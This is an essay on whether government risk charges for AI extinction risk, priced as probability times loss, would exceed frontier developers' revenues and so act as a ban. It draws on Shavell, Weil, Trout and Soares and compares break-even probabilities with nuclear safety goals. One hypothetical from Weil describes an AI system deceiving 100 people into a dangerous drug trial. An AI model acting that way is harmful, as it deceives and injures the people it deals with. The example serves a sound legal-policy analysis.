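# Risk charges on AI developers that exceed their revenues, and whether they amount to a ban

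## What a risk charge is and when a charge stops an activity

A risk charge on AI is a payment that a government would collect from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, for the catastrophes their systems might cause. Developers would pay before any catastrophe happened, and the amount would depend on how likely and how severe the catastrophe was. Economists have long recommended charges of this kind for pollution and similar hazards, because a company that pays for the risk it creates has a reason to reduce it. Human extinction is a harder case because the loss is so large that even a small probability may yield a charge no developer could pay. A charge meant to price the risk may then stop the activity altogether.

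### Paying for a risk in advance

An external cost is a cost that an activity imposes on people who had no say in it and are not compensated for it. For example, neighbours breathe a factory's smoke, but the price of the factory's goods does not include the harm to them. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax could correct this. A Pigouvian charge is a tax or fee equal to an activity's external cost, so that whoever causes the cost takes it into account. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen (2026) count catastrophic risk among the external costs of AI, because developers capture the gains from frontier models while the risk falls on society and future generations, and nothing makes developers account for that risk when they decide to scale up or release a model. They also warn that the probability and the expected harm are speculative, which makes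 it hard to set the amount of a charge.

For a harm that may never happen, the charge has to equal the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the Harvard law professor Steven Shavell gives the example of a firm whose release of pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected loss is $10,000, so the charge is also $10,000.

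Suppose the firm earns $50,000 from the process after its other costs. It pays the $10,000 charge, keeps $40,000 and continues. If it earned only $6,000, it would stop, and an economist would approve because the process would be worth less to the firm than it costs the neighbours on average. Suppose also that a $2,000 filter would halve the probability of harm. The filter would reduce the charge by $5,000, so the firm would buy it without an official ordering it to.

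In Shavell's notation, a firm spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), and the harm is h. A firm that pays the expected harm, p(x)h, will choose x to minimize x + p(x)h, which is also what society would want, because that sum is the total cost of precautions and accidents. The firm will take up the activity only if its benefit b exceeds this total. A government that sets such a charge must estimate the expected harm, but it need not know which precautions work best or what they cost. Governments seldom use such charges, however, and Shavell describes liability and regulation as the main ways societies control risk.

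### Why damages after the event cannot deter extinction

Courts usually deal with accidents after they happen, when the victims sue. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. This should work as well as a charge, because a firm with a 1% chance of owing $1 million expects to lose $10,000, the same as under a charge equal to the expected harm.

The equivalence fails when the firm cannot pay the damages it might owe, because the prospect of owing them does not deter it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. In the original analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability just like one that brings $30,000. The injurer's assets, y, replace the harm in the calculation, and the activity looks worthwhile whenever b exceeds x + p(x)y. Too many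 people then take up the activity, and they take too little care. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, if the polluting firm has only $100,000, it expects to lose $1,000 to a lawsuit rather than $10,000. A $2,000 filter that halves the risk would save it only $500, so it does not buy the filter.

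In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) applies this to AI. After a large enough catastrophe, either a damages award would bankrupt the developer or no working legal system would remain to enforce it. In the extreme case, Weil wrote in an online comment, "no one is alive to sue or be sued". Weil's essay in Noema considers an AI system that kills a million people, and argues that past the point of bankruptcy, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets bigger.

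That extreme case is worse than bankruptcy, in a way Shavell's formula makes plain. A bankrupt firm at least loses everything it has, so the threat of a lawsuit retains some force, in proportion to y. After extinction there is no developer to pay, no victim to receive the money and no court to order the payment. The financial threat is zero however rich the developer was. (Its staff would die as well, which may make them careful, but liability adds nothing to that motive.)

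For smaller disasters, the developer's wealth matters a good deal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) examines whether AI companies could meet a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could, but several startups plausibly could not, given their finances as of mid-2025. The startups have grown a great deal since then, which helps them meet a $20 billion liability but would not help them cover the damages from extinction.

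Weil proposes to keep the courts involved by making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each plaintiff collects a further $20 million in punitive damages. The developer thus pays for the larger risk while the company still exists and somebody can still collect. Weil prefers this to a tax because nobody can measure how much a given action by an AI company adds to the risk, as one roughly can for a ton of carbon dioxide. A jury would at least know how a particular system had failed.

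But the scheme depends on near misses. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that if a catastrophe is likely to happen without a near miss first, courts will have no earlier case in which to award the damages, and developers will have too little reason to prevent it. For such a risk, the government has to collect the money beforehand, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Collecting beforehand also helps because the expected loss is usually far smaller than the loss itself, so a firm that could never pay for the accident may well be able to pay for the risk. Shavell's polluter, with assets of $100,000, can pay the $10,000 expected loss but could cover only a tenth of the $1 million loss. For the same reason, Shavell is wary of rules that allow only wealthy firms to carry out a dangerous activity. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage while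 its expected losses are around $100,000. A requirement to hold $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could and would have paid the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, argues more generally that such requirements may exclude people who ought to take part. A requirement to hold enough assets to cover the loss from extinction would exclude everybody.

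But an advance payment has this advantage only if the firm can afford it. Shavell proved in 1986 that compulsory full insurance gives injurers the right incentives if insurers can observe how careful they are, but he assumed that injurers could afford the premium. The polluter can afford its charge of $10,000, which is 1% of a possible $1 million harm. If the possible harm rises to $100 million and the probability stays at 1%, the charge becomes $1 million, ten times everything the firm owns, so the firm can pay neither the charge nor the damages.

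### Trout's indemnification scheme

A 2024 proposal by Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, brings this difficulty to AI. Under it, the government would act as insurer of last resort for risks that private insurers will not cover, including extinction. Developers would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a threshold of computing power. In return, the government would cover the losses the model might cause.

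The fee would vary with the risk, which officials would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers' own. A developer who persuaded them that its model was safer would pay less. Trout recommended spending the proceeds on safety research through a matching fund. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and their contributions would determine how much public money each project received. Charging at the training stage also fits the advice of Faivre and Cen, who favour taxing close to the source of a harm when the harm is hard to reverse.

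The scheme works as insurance if a government survives the disaster, but the indemnity would be worth nothing after extinction, since nobody would be left to claim it. Trout accepts this in a footnote to the 2025 article, writing that for literally existential risks the purpose of the scheme is to make developers bear the external cost, and that the premiums are "effectively a Pigouvian tax".

Trout aimed for the socially optimal level of care, which in Shavell's model requires a fee equal to the entire expected loss. Adding up these fees over a year's training runs gives a full risk charge, a yearly charge equal to the whole expected loss from a developer's activity, with no cap or discount. Trout did not estimate the fee or ask whether developers could pay it.

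The omission matters because Trout does not want to stop AI development. The 2025 article recommends that a few leading developers carry private cover of about $2 billion or more against specified catastrophes, at premiums that Trout judges high but affordable for the major developers. It also describes a complete halt caused by a lack of available insurance as a "pyrrhic victory". *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) sets out the companion proposal, which limits liability, following the example of nuclear power. A limit on cover keeps the premium down because the insurer prices only the losses below it. The government indemnity for extinction has no such limit if the fee is to reflect the whole risk. Trout's scheme could therefore cause the halt that Trout wants to avoid, depending on numbers that the proposal left open.

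### The shutdown condition

A company keeps an activity going as long as the activity brings in more than the company would save by stopping. If R is the revenue, V is the costs that would disappear if the activity stopped (electricity, rented chips, many of the salaries) and F is the charge, the company continues when R − V is at least F and stops when F is larger. Money already spent on chips and buildings does not affect the decision, except for what the company could recover by selling them. Over a longer period, the company also has to replace its equipment out of what it earns, so a smaller charge is enough to make it stop.

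A developer with $10 billion of yearly revenue and $8 billion of avoidable costs has $2 billion from which to pay a charge. A charge of $3 billion would stop it, although that is less than a third of its revenue. A charge above $10 billion would stop it even if it had no other costs. A charge greater than revenue is therefore enough to end the activity, but a smaller charge can also end it. Comparing the charge with revenue makes developers look better able to pay than they are, but people tend to do so because revenue is the figure companies publish.

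However, investors will cover losses for years if they expect profits later. According to estimates collected by Trout, OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost about $5 billion, and investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. Such investors might pay a charge above revenue once or twice, but they would be unlikely to do so if they expected the charge to exceed revenue every year, because they could not expect a later profit.

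A developer might also try to pass the charge on to its customers. Faivre and Cen note that this can serve the purpose of a corrective tax, since higher prices reduce demand. But a developer has less room to do this than under a tax on each sale, because a fee on a training run is the same however many customers the model attracts. A developer already asking the most profitable price would gain nothing by raising it. It could raise its price if competitors left the market and their customers switched to it, so a charge that drives out most of the industry might leave one company in business.

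A charge can end frontier training without putting any of the companies involved out of business. Under Trout's design, the fee attaches to a new training run, so a developer will compare it with what that run would add to its earnings, not with its total revenue. Alphabet could pay a very large fee out of its advertising revenue, but it would still not train a new model that it expected to earn less than the fee. A smaller developer could cancel its next model and keep selling the current one, or train below the threshold.

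Mandatory private insurance can also stop an activity. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance that scales with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer who could find neither an affordable policy nor investors willing to put up the capital could not deploy the model.

### Three things that "ban" can mean

Faivre and Cen observe that a tax, unlike a prohibition, puts a price on the harmful activity. Companies can treat the tax as a fee and continue as long as the activity is still profitable after the tax. When it is not profitable for anyone, the activity stops, and it is natural to call the charge a ban, though the word then covers three quite different situations.

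A legal prohibition forbids an activity whatever its level of risk. Weil mentions a worldwide ban on developing models beyond some capability threshold as the only rule that could ensure safety at present. Under such a ban, a developer who found a way to make such a model perfectly safe would still break the law by building it.

A conditional exclusion is a charge that nobody can afford at today's risk but that somebody could afford at a lower one. The polluter in the earlier example could cause $100 million of harm and earns $50,000 after other costs. At a probability of 1%, the charge is $1 million and the firm shuts. Because the charge falls in proportion to the probability, the owner can work out how much safer the plant must be to reopen. If better equipment cuts the probability to 0.01%, the charge falls to $10,000, and the firm can reopen if the equipment costs less than the remaining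 $40,000.

A charge permanently excludes an activity when no achievable level of safety would make the charge affordable. The polluter breaks even at a probability of 0.05%, before spending anything on equipment. If the best possible equipment lowers the risk only to 0.1%, the charge is still $100,000 and the firm never reopens. For the owner, the result is the same as a ban, even if the statute does not forbid the process.

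An unaffordable charge on AI can exclude developers permanently or only until they reduce the risk. Which it does depends partly on how low engineering can bring the risk and at what cost, and partly on whether the people who set the charge can tell when the risk has fallen. In Shavell's 1986 model, injurers who must buy full insurance take the right amount of care if the insurer can observe it. If the insurer cannot, they take none, because care does not lower their premium. Similarly, a fee based only on computing power would fall if a developer trained smaller models, but not if it made a breakthrough in safety. A nominally conditional exclusion would then be permanent for any developer who wanted to train at the frontier.

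## The expected loss set against developers' revenues

Trout never put a figure on the fee, but a rough estimate takes one multiplication. Let p be the annual probability that a developer's activity causes the catastrophe, and let L be the loss in dollars. The full risk charge C for the year is

C = p × L

The break-even probability, p*, is the annual probability at which this charge equals the developer's annual revenue, R:

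p* = R / L

For a developer with revenue of $10 billion and a potential loss of $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion dollars), the break-even probability is 1 in 100,000. If the actual probability is 1 in 10,000, the charge is $100 billion, ten times the developer's revenue. If it is 1 in a million, the charge is $1 billion, a tenth of its revenue.

These probabilities are for a single year, and the risk accumulates. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe from 2026 to 2100 is about 7%.

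### What the developers earn

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before it listed on the stock market in November 2026, so its figures are the most reliable. It had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion. Anthropic has not yet brought in that much in a year, because its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

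OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is not yet publicly listed, so its figures come from press reports. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, collected reports that OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue in the same quarter and told investors that it ended September at roughly $50 billion a year. Such annualised figures are imprecise. In late September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The two companies' figures are also not directly comparable. Anthropic's total takes in what cloud partners sell on its behalf, whereas for some partner sales OpenAI records only the portion it keeps, so the same sale can appear larger in Anthropic's accounts.

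Google's AI business is hard to separate from the rest of Alphabet, its parent company. The closest figure in the accounts is Google Cloud's revenue, which was $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That figure includes sales of ordinary computing and storage. It also leaves out the advertising revenue that Google earns from AI, which Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited with the fastest growth in search queries in five years. Adding Google Cloud's revenue to Anthropic's would count some money twice, because Anthropic rents computing from Google.

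| | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Four times that | Operating result for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | −$0.6 billion (adjusted: +$2.5 billion) |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $40 billion | adjusted: −$10.9 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | $123 billion | +$11.1 billion |
| Alphabet as a whole | $127.6 billion | $510 billion | +$40.6 billion |

Anthropic has the larger revenue of the two companies that mainly build and sell AI models, so it is a fairly generous test of whether such a company could pay.

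### Break-even probabilities for three losses

The charge also depends on the dollar value of the loss. A low figure, from a 2023 online comment, is 20 times the world's yearly output, or about $2 quadrillion. A US agency might instead count only the 340 million people in the United States, at $10 million each, for a total of $3.4 quadrillion. The $10 million is close to the value of a statistical life that US agencies use, which is the total people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Counting all 8.2 billion people alive at the same value gives $82 quadrillion.

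| Loss | Size | Break-even probability at $68 billion of revenue | Charge at 0.1% a year | Charge as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times world output | $2 quadrillion | 1 in 29,000 | $2 trillion | 29 |
| US lives at $10 million each | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 50,000 | $3.4 trillion | 50 |
| All lives at $10 million each | $82 quadrillion | 1 in 1.2 million | $82 trillion | 1,200 |

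The $2 quadrillion for 20 years of world output is less than the value placed on American lives alone because it comes to only about $244,000 for each person on Earth, a fortieth of the $10 million used in the other two rows. It covers lost production and does not include any value for the deaths themselves.

Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion comes to about $8.30 for each person alive. If a life is worth $10 million, a 1 in 1.2 million chance of losing it is also worth about $8.30, so at that probability, the break-even figure in the bottom row, Anthropic's revenue would just cover the risk. At 0.1% a year, Anthropic would owe each person $10,000 a year.

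The total is $82 trillion, while the whole world produces somewhat over $100 trillion a year. No government could collect that much from AI companies or anyone else. The charge would raise no money and, in practice, would only keep developers from doing whatever triggered it.

The last column also shows how much the risk would have to fall for the charge to equal revenue. A fiftyfold reduction is a demanding but intelligible target. For a 1,200-fold reduction, officials would need to tell whether the risk of an event that has never happened is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1.2 million.

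Revenue growth changes the result as much as safety does. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $5.6 billion a year, and its break-even probability for US lives was about 1 in 600,000. A year later, that probability was 1 in 50,000. Anthropic could therefore afford to impose twelve times as much risk, whether or not its models had become safer. This is partly how a price is supposed to work, since customers who pay more show that the product is worth more to them. But revenue is only a partial measure of that worth, because it leaves out benefits that nobody pays the developer for.

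### The $100 billion calculation

The commenter who in 2023 valued the world at 20 times its yearly output, or $2 quadrillion, also calculated what is probably the lowest charge that anyone has seriously proposed for extinction. The comment was a reply to an essay proposing that AI companies buy "apocalypse insurance". It used a forecast by superforecasters, people with good records at predicting world events, who had put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. Multiplying that by $2 quadrillion gives an expected loss of $7.6 trillion. The commenter divided this equally over the 77 years until 2100, which came to about $100 billion a year for the whole industry. This assumes an annual probability of about 1 in 20,000.

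The commenter thought this was a vast underestimate because it ignored the value of human life, but also distrusted the method. Under it, anyone whose actions had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world by 2100 would owe about $1 million a year. The commenter could not decide whether that was absurd or whether people have poor intuitions about how large such a risk is.

At the time, $99 billion was far more than the industry could pay. It was about 27 times OpenAI's 2024 revenue, on the estimate that Trout collected. But in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion, or $108 billion at a yearly rate, which is enough to cover the charge for the entire industry. If they divided the charge in proportion to their revenues, Anthropic would owe $62 billion and OpenAI $37 billion, about 92% of what each takes in. Neither could run its business for long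 on the remaining 8%. Still, the charge is no longer far above revenue in every plausible version.

The result is sensitive to each input. With the annual probability still at 1 in 20,000, valuing US lives at $10 million each raises the industry's charge to $170 billion. Counting everyone in the world at the same value raises it to $4.1 trillion, or 38 times the two companies' combined revenue.

The annual charge also depends on when the risk falls. Equal instalments suit a risk that is the same every year, but many people who worry about AI expect most of the danger to come in a short period, when systems first surpass human abilities. With the same forecast and the same loss, if the whole 0.38% fell within ten years, a charge that followed the risk would be $760 billion a year, or seven times the two companies' combined revenue.

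### Sums too large to impose

The website Extinction Bounties has a table of much higher figures. Its anonymous author wants governments to fine people who develop frontier models and to pay the fines to whoever reports them, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's formula, the fine equals the expected harm divided by the probability of catching the offender. If the authorities catch half of all offenders, the fine is twice the expected harm, so offenders still pay for the harm on average. A company with enormous data centres is easy to detect, so a frontier developer's fine would be close to a full risk charge.

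The author values all 8.2 billion lives at $10 million each. The expected harm is then $82 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, $8.2 trillion for 1 in 10,000, $82 trillion for 1 in 1,000 and $8.2 quadrillion for 1 in 10. The author's table gives no period for these probabilities. If they are annual, the expected harm from even a one-in-a-million risk would exceed Anthropic's yearly revenue. The author calls these figures a lower bound because they leave out future generations. He or she concludes that they are far too large to be credible as fines on people or even on whole companies.

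The author then argues that deterrence does not require such large charges. AI researchers have many other career options, so a fine of $1 million per person, repeated daily if necessary, would deter them just as well. This seems right if the aim is to stop the work, since a developer that cannot pay $100 billion will behave no differently when it owes $82 trillion. But a flat fine does not depend on the size of the risk, so a researcher who made a model a thousand times safer would owe just as much as before. Under a full risk charge, that researcher's employer would owe a thousandth of the original amount.

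### Profit, market value and borrowing

Anthropic currently spends about as much as it takes in. Its third-quarter operating expenses were $17.5 billion, as Nolan reported, which left an operating loss of $567 million. The expenses included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic had an adjusted margin of 15%, or about $10 billion a year. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it dilutes existing shareholders. If the charge comes out of that $10 billion, the break-even probability for US lives falls from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 340,000.

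But not all of Anthropic's costs would disappear if it stopped. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. If it cannot cancel those contracts, it owes the money whether or not it trains another model. That would lead it to accept a larger charge before stopping than a company that rents its chips by the month. It could recover some of the money by reselling the capacity, or escape the contracts through bankruptcy.

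One year's earnings are also a poor guide to what a company can pay while its investors are waiting for later profits. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion was larger than its revenue, yet the company is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). For a company growing this fast, it makes more sense to compare all the charges it expects to pay with all the profits it expects to make.

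The stock market provides an estimate of those profits. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and $1.6 trillion by the end of the week, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026). Investors who want a return of 10% a year would pay $1.6 trillion for a permanent income of $160 billion a year. A permanent charge of $160 billion a year would therefore wipe out the company's value, while a smaller one would leave shareholders with some of it. On this measure, Anthropic could rationally continue under a charge of more than twice its present revenue, provided investors covered the shortfall until the company had grown.

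| What Anthropic would pay from | Amount | Break-even probability for US lives | Charge at 0.1% a year as a multiple of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | $10 billion a year | 1 in 340,000 | 340 |
| Revenue | $68 billion a year | 1 in 50,000 | 50 |
| Market value, as a permanent income at 10% | $160 billion a year | 1 in 21,000 | 21 |
| The whole market value, in a single payment | $1.6 trillion | 1 in 2,100 | 2 |

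The comparison depends more on which of the three losses is used than on which yearly amount it is set against. The largest loss is 41 times the smallest, while the highest yearly amount in the table is 16 times the lowest. At an annual probability of 0.1%, one year's charge for US lives is $3.4 trillion, twice what the company is worth. Alphabet could not pay that either, since the charge is nearly seven times its yearly revenue. It also has little cash to spare at present. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, put Alphabet's third-quarter capital spending at $51.4 billion and its free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion.

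Market value is also hard to turn into cash. Anthropic's share sale was the largest in history, and together with a private placement it raised just over $107 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Together, these sums would cover the $3.4 trillion charge for 27 days, or Anthropic's $62 billion share of the 2023 charge for about four years.

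Borrowing would slightly increase the amount a developer could pay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that the company hopes to earn an investment-grade credit rating and borrow at some point. At an interest rate of 6%, its adjusted profit would cover the interest on about $170 billion, enough to pay the larger charge for another 18 days. Lenders, like shareholders, might fund a developer through a few expensive years but not indefinitely.

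A developer might instead offer a share of its future wealth. The essay on apocalypse insurance allowed for this, but the commenter who had calculated the $100 billion charge thought it a loophole that made the plan almost worthless. If OpenAI planned to keep 10% of the universe after building superintelligence and leave the rest to humanity, it could offer to keep 9% instead. The extra 1% would nominally be worth far more than $100 billion, but OpenAI would have paid nothing yet and the danger would be just as great. A government could close the loophole by accepting only money, or shares that it could sell immediately.

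## The view that an unaffordable charge rightly stops development

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed apocalypse insurance in 2023. He wanted premiums that would "make reckless behavior monetarily infeasible", so he would not be surprised by a charge that no developer could pay. In his view, a developer that cannot pay should stop, just as a shopper who cannot pay for a coat should leave it in the shop.

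### Uncovered risk as theft

Soares was writing for libertarians, who might be expected to oppose a shutdown of AI because they want free markets and a small state. He began with a rule they accept, that one person's right to swing a fist ends where another person's nose begins. Under the same rule, a factory owner whose lead dust poisons the child next door has to pay for the damage.

Soares then extended the rule to harms that may never happen. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth. On average one of them will cause it, and a pool holding a tenth of everyone's wealth would cover the damage. He called taking the risk without such cover "just theft with extra steps", because the person who takes it keeps the gains if things go well and leaves the victims with the loss if they go badly.

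Pooled insurance doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Critics had told Soares that an insurer would therefore sell a policy against the end of the world very cheaply. He answered that the money must go to the people at risk, before any disaster. Airlines, for example, fly over houses, and a crash could kill the people below. If the risk is small and the flight is valuable, the airline could pay each household enough that it would rather accept the risk and the money than have neither, and still earn a profit. Soares thinks AI developers owe the same offer to everyone alive. He wrote that what they are doing is theft "until and unless you can pay all the people whose lives you're risking".

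A Pigouvian charge deters a polluter no matter who receives the money, and Trout would spend it on safety research. For Soares, the money must go to the people at risk, because he is describing a trade, which both sides must agree to.

That makes refusals a serious problem. One reader of the essay would have accepted a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but said that with a fortune of $50 million no sum would be enough. The reader concluded that a single rich person could make a developer uninsurable, since the developer has to compensate everyone at once. The reader's $1 million price is about $6 million per expected death, not far from the $10 million that US agencies use. But money is no use to the dead, so the price people ask rises faster than the risk, and at some point many would refuse any offer. At a risk of one in a million, few people would refuse $10 million, and most would probably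 accept $10.

Lawyers distinguish between rights that others can take only with the owner's consent, such as ownership of a house, and rights that others may infringe if they pay a sum set by a court. A full risk charge treats safety from extinction as the second kind, since officials set the price and nobody has a veto. This makes the scheme workable but somewhat weakens the argument from theft, because the sale is still forced. Soares seems to accept this, since he would bill airlines for the risk to people on the ground but would not let each household cancel flights. If he insisted on consent, one refusal would stop any activity, however small the risk, and children and future generations could never consent at all. Refusals matter most where the risk is high. There they suggest that the official price is too low, though developers could not pay even that price.

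Another reader objected that a payment made in advance, whatever the outcome, is not insurance. The objection is correct about the word, and "charge" is the better name. But an insurer that sets its premiums too low loses money when claims arrive, so it has a reason to estimate the risk carefully. The charge creates no such incentive, because nobody would lose money by underpricing extinction. Soares suggested large prediction markets, where people bet real money on future events, but nobody would be alive to collect a winning bet on extinction. People who expect a catastrophe could instead borrow money now and promise to repay extra if the world survives. At an annual probability of 1 in 50,000, the fair extra repayment on $100 borrowed for a year is a fifth of a cent, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in interest rates. Officials would therefore have to choose a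 probability without much help from markets.

### Whether anyone could invent such a cost

Some libertarian readers worried about giving officials that power. One wrote that anyone who wants to restrict another person's freedom need only "make up an externality to suit". A city could, for example, forbid homosexuality by claiming that God might punish everyone with a hurricane. Another reader replied that this confused two kinds of dispute. A man who drops litter may admit that it harms wildlife and still refuse to pay, whereas a man accused of causing a hurricane denies causing it. Courts have to settle the second kind, which they can do only if people broadly agree about what causes what.

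Some libertarians would dismiss the claim against AI developers. The economist Murray Rothbard held that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may use force against it, and a court has no past extinctions to examine as it has past cases of lead poisoning. But the people who run the AI companies describe this risk too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Anthropic would therefore find it hard to argue that the harm is imaginary, though it could still dispute the amount of a charge, because Amodei's figure is not an annual probability and may include disasters that people would survive.

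### Borrowing against the future, and why states would have to act

Soares would let developers make some of their payments out of the value their technology later creates. His conditions would mostly prevent OpenAI, for example, from paying by offering humanity an extra 1% of the universe. He wrote that the resources humanity might one day use in space are "not quite theirs to give", so a developer could perhaps borrow only against its own share. He also asked whether a developer should be able to borrow against all the value its AI would create. If a safer company would have produced the same gains a little later, the first developer has only made them arrive sooner. The promised future is also worth less as security for a loan when the project is riskier.

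He left other matters open, including how to assess the risk and how to bill developers on behalf of people who might never be born. When commenters called the proposal underspecified, he agreed and said he had aimed to show that a free-market thinker can object to what the developers are doing. His formula set the premium at the risk of destroying the world multiplied by the value of everything humanity could eventually have in space, a loss that would be far larger than the $82 quadrillion for everyone now alive.

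He argued that the exact numbers would hardly matter at present. He cited a figure that 93% of people working on the problem see at least a 10% chance that AI destroys a large fraction of the future's value. This sample is skewed, because people who choose to work on the problem are more worried than most. But if each life is valued at $10 million, a 10% risk of extinction comes to $1 million for every person on Earth. Even if the true risk were a thousandth of that, the total charge would be $8.2 trillion, so insurers and developers could disagree widely about the probability and still agree that nobody could pay.

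Soares would prefer that companies and individuals refuse to trade with a developer that had not paid, as they might with a thief, so that nobody would need to use force. He doubted that humanity could organise this, so he called for a worldwide shutdown that states would enforce through an alliance, as they have done with nuclear weapons, until people understood what they were doing. He did not expect this to work either. He had spent years on technical research partly because he had little faith in governments, and turned to them as a last resort when the research made little progress.

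Government enforcement also addresses the difficulty developers face in stopping alone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune (2026) that he believes the head of every main AI company "wants to disarm". Russell said none can do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and its investors would dismiss whoever was responsible. A charge on all of them at once removes this obstacle, but only for companies under that government's authority. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It would presumably catch up about as quickly if an unaffordable charge stopped American development.

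### Weil's insurance test

Weil reached a similar conclusion in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview. Weil defended mandatory insurance, with a regulator setting the required cover at the worst harm a new system could do, and called a developer's ability to afford such a policy "a pretty good proxy" for whether the expected benefits to society exceed the expected costs.

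A premium roughly follows the expected harm, so a system whose revenue could not cover its premium is probably not worth its risk. Requiring insurance also takes that judgment away from the developer. Some people in the industry do not believe in extinction risk, so the threat of damages would not make them careful. But they would still have to persuade an insurer, whose business depends on not being too optimistic.

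Weil illustrated the need for this with a company that has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. Even if it were worth $1.6 trillion, as Anthropic was in November 2026, its expected loss would be only $1.6 million, so the gamble looks excellent to the company. Weil said the world loses on it. That is true if destroying the world is valued as a loss of $82 quadrillion, which makes the expected loss $82 billion. At $2 quadrillion, the lowest of the earlier valuations, the expected loss is only $2 billion and the world comes out ahead. Weil was counting "all future civilization" as well as eight billion lives, which is enough to support the conclusion but makes it depend heavily on how one values people who do not exist yet.

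The insurance test has a more basic problem with extinction. Weil's understanding was that the largest insurance policies cover around $10 billion, which at $10 million a life would pay for about 1,000 deaths. Requiring $82 quadrillion of cover would exclude every developer, as would requiring that much in assets. If the regulator instead accepted an ordinary insurer's promise, the policy would be nearly free, because the insurer would never have to pay out. For losses too large to insure, Weil therefore relies on punitive damages after near misses. As a thought experiment, one can still ask whether an insurer that somehow had to pay for extinction would offer a premium the developer could afford, which amounts to asking whether the developer could pay the full risk charge.

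### The charge as a safety standard

People who hold this view deny that they are proposing a ban. Weil argues that strict liability, properly applied, discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. He told AXRP that someone who thought a system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction should wait, perhaps six months, until researchers had better tools for examining it. An unaffordable full risk charge would likewise exclude a developer only until its annual probability fell below the break-even probability. For Anthropic, the break-even probability is between 1 in 29,000 and 1 in 1.2 million, depending on the value of the loss. The charge then works like a safety standard and can be compared with existing ones.

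Nuclear regulators have the most developed safety goals. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) collects the numbers that different countries use.

| Event | Highest acceptable probability in a year |
|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor core (US objective) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release of radioactivity (US objective) | 1 in 100,000 |
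| Large release from a new plant (Canada, China, Hungary) | 1 in 1 million |
| Accident killing 100 people (UK, minimum standard for new sites) | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same accident (UK, point at which the regulator stops asking for more) | 1 in 10 million |
| Prompt death of a person living near a plant (US goal) | 1 in 2 million |
| Extinction, at Anthropic's break-even probability for US lives | 1 in 50,000 |
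| Extinction, at Anthropic's break-even probability for all lives | 1 in 1.2 million |

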